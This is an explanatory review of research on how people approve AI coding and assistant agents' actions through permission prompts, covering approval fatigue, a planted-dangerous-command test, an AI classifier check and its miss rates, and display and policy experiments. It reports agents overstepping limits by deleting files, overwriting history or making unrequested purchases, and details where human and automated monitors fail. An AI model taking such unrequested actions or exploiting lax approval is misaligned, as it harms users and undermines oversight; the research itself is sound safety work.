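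*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Fifteen asked the user for approval while the agent was working, and these systems gave the user very different amounts of information.

| What the user sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only a question such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
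| The exact command | Claude Code |
| The command and why it may be risky | Gemini CLI (requests for wider access), Microsoft Agent Framework |
| The changes to a file | Claude Code (file edits), Devin |
| A plan for the whole task | Devin |
| A summary that expands to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

Most prompts show the exact command on a single line. More informative displays usually accompany less frequent decisions, such as approving a plan. Wang and colleagues describe no system that states a probability of harm. Microsoft's framework can make an agent consult a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, but that confidence estimate is used to determine when to ask.

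Even seeing the exact command may not tell the user what will happen, because a command that runs a script looks the same whatever the script does. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or exposed files, or had weaknesses that could let this happen. An uninformative permission prompt contributed to 31 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. These reports can't show how common either problem is, since most approvals never lead to a public complaint.

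Many systems also offer an "always allow" button. One click can cover thousands of later actions, so the risk that matters is their combined risk, but the prompt shows only the first action. Wang and colleagues found that these permissions tend to accumulate and few systems help users withdraw them.

### How closely people say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the point of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

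This loss of attention after many requests, known as approval fatigue, doesn't affect all requests equally. In the survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to save effort if harmful actions look unusual, but it fails when one looks routine.

People who check an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading customer data. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code doesn't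 make up for careless approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action.

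All these figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it.

### A planted dangerous command

Usage data avoid that problem but are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

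People could approve 97% of requests even if they reviewed each one carefully. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who judges every request perfectly will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because the agent misunderstood the task or chose a clumsy approach, while most single commands are routine steps in work the user has already requested.

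To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it had no effect.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. About 17% stopped it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

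The decline among testers fits approval fatigue, but it could have other causes. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster than the others from the start.

The low overall figure may exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may have read the command and assumed it could do no real damage in a test environment. Anthropic published the results while announcing that the automatic check would become the default for many customers, so it had an interest in showing the check beat human review.

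These testers would also have added little to the automatic check. They stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. By comparison, they stopped 15% of the commands that it caught, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch.

Anthropic also had a model rate the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users chose their own settings, and those who insist on manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged.

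### How reliable the automatic check is

The check uses the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. In the version Anthropic described in its earlier post, a quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions. Of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

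The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't necessarily permit the agent to overwrite the work's history.

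Anthropic wrote that the check is much better for people who would otherwise skip approval, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. In August, the company still advised customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester study suggests that few people still review carefully by the fiftieth prompt, so this advice works best if people have to review only high-stakes changes.

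### Not reading and not understanding

Someone who approves a dangerous action may have skipped the prompt, misunderstood it, or understood it and judged the risk acceptable. If people who don't read a prompt always approve it, then:

share stopped = share who read the prompt × share of readers who reject it

Very different combinations of reading and rejecting could produce the testers' 13.6%. Perhaps 20% read the prompt and 68% of those rejected it. A perfect display could then raise the share stopped to only 20%, unless it also got more people to read. Or perhaps everyone read the prompt and only 13.6% rejected it, in which case a better display might help a great deal. Anthropic's published results don't distinguish between these possibilities. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, so inattention or indifference is a likelier explanation than misunderstanding.

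The formula also shows that a better probability format helps little when few overseers read the prompt. Suppose 20% of overseers read it and half of those reject a harmful action, so they stop 10% of such actions. A format that leads 80% of readers to reject the action would raise the total to 16%. Keeping the old format but getting 60% of overseers to read the prompt would instead raise it to 30%. Sending fewer prompts might get more overseers to read them, since attention seems to fall as prompts accumulate.

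Some displays may improve both attention and understanding. Most people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they look more closely at requests to delete files, so a prominent notice such as "deletes 4,000 files" might make more people stop and read. Putting a warning on every prompt would probably weaken that effect.

### Showing the consequence instead of the command

Some requests would mislead even a careful reader, because the reason to reject them lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which it has filled with detailed invoice records. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file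 contains those records.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of displaying such requests. They assigned 80 volunteers evenly to the four displays, and each volunteer decided on 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The first display gave a short description of the action, as a conventional prompt does. The second added the exact details of the request, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the action. In the auditor example, it stated that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment that came from the detailed records. It highlighted the steps that showed this but did not label the action a violation.

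| Display | Approved unsafe requests | Approved legitimate requests | Acceptance gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33 seconds |

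The acceptance gap, the measure used earlier for hedges, grew with each display. This means people became better at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones, not just more suspicious of all requests.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the additional benefit of organising them is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Approvals of legitimate requests were 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

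Because half of the requests were unsafe, the study understates what the extra caution would cost in ordinary work. Compared with the short description, the consequence display cut approvals of unsafe requests by 31 percentage points and approvals of legitimate ones by 6. If the same changes occurred at work, where each legitimate action gained $1,000 and one request in 100 was harmful, the display would save more than it lost when a harm cost more than about $19,000. If one request in 1,000 was harmful, a harm would have to cost more than about $189,000.

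The typical decision also took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence display than with the short description, which adds up to 28 minutes over 100 prompts. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, too few to show whether they would keep reading the consequence display after 50 or more. A company could reserve it for actions that could cause large losses.

The consequence display also depends on software that tracks what the agent has done. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89%. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might trust a summary that is worded confidently but wrong, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

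Another approach is to let the agent act but make its changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of changed files instead of predicting what a command will do. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. The benchmark tested agents, so it doesn't show how often a hurried person would spot a harmful change in the list. The user also can't take back a password once the agent has read it, so the agent still needs permission to open sensitive files.

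### When a rule only says "ask"

Letting people write their own rules in advance could reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

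One group approved or rejected each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Decided every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote their own rules |
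|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked (exploratory) | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than the other groups. After adjustment, the share they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than for people who decided every action and 14.5 points lower than for people who had the model's help. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan put some late recruits directly into the rule-writing group instead of assigning them at random, but the result was similar without them. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because people also had to write them.

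Yan's exploratory analyses, which were not part of the registered tests, suggest why the rules protected people so little. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Unlike the limits in the previous section, which decide a case as soon as the estimate arrives, an "ask" rule postpones the decision until the assistant is waiting for an answer. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through only 15.

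The reason for the high approval rate is unclear. People in the rule-writing group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so those who objected most strongly to a kind of action may have chosen "never" and been left out of the comparison. That explains at most part of the high rate, because even if the actions blocked by "never" rules count as refusals, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided every action. People may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the study did not test this.

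Not every approval was a misreading. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount of money or the recipient, and some people may have been happy to buy $12 of travel insurance they hadn't requested. The money was imaginary, so they may also have been more generous than usual. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so an overseer's sense of control is weak evidence that harmful actions are being stopped.

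The second group's results also matter for systems that refer only doubtful cases to a person. Seven of the ten actions the model referred went beyond the user's tasks, so false alarms were much less of a problem than when harm is rare. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. The model had identified every action that went too far, but the prompts did not recommend rejecting any of them.

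### Probabilities in permission prompts

None of these experiments gave people a probability of harm. Hossain and colleagues varied the information in the prompt, Yan varied when people made decisions and how many they made, and Anthropic compared people at different points in a session. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people approving an agent's actions respond better to "0.1%", "1 in 1,000" or "very unlikely". The evidence on those formats comes from studies of forecasts, gambles and advice, where people usually had good reason to look at the number.

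An experiment on permission prompts would need to record whether people read the probability, for example by asking them to recall it right after deciding. It would also need a large sample. If only 14% of people read the prompt, a study of 1,000 people comparing two formats would have about 70 readers for each. If 65% of readers rejected a harmful action with one format and 50% with the other, a study of that size would probably miss the difference.
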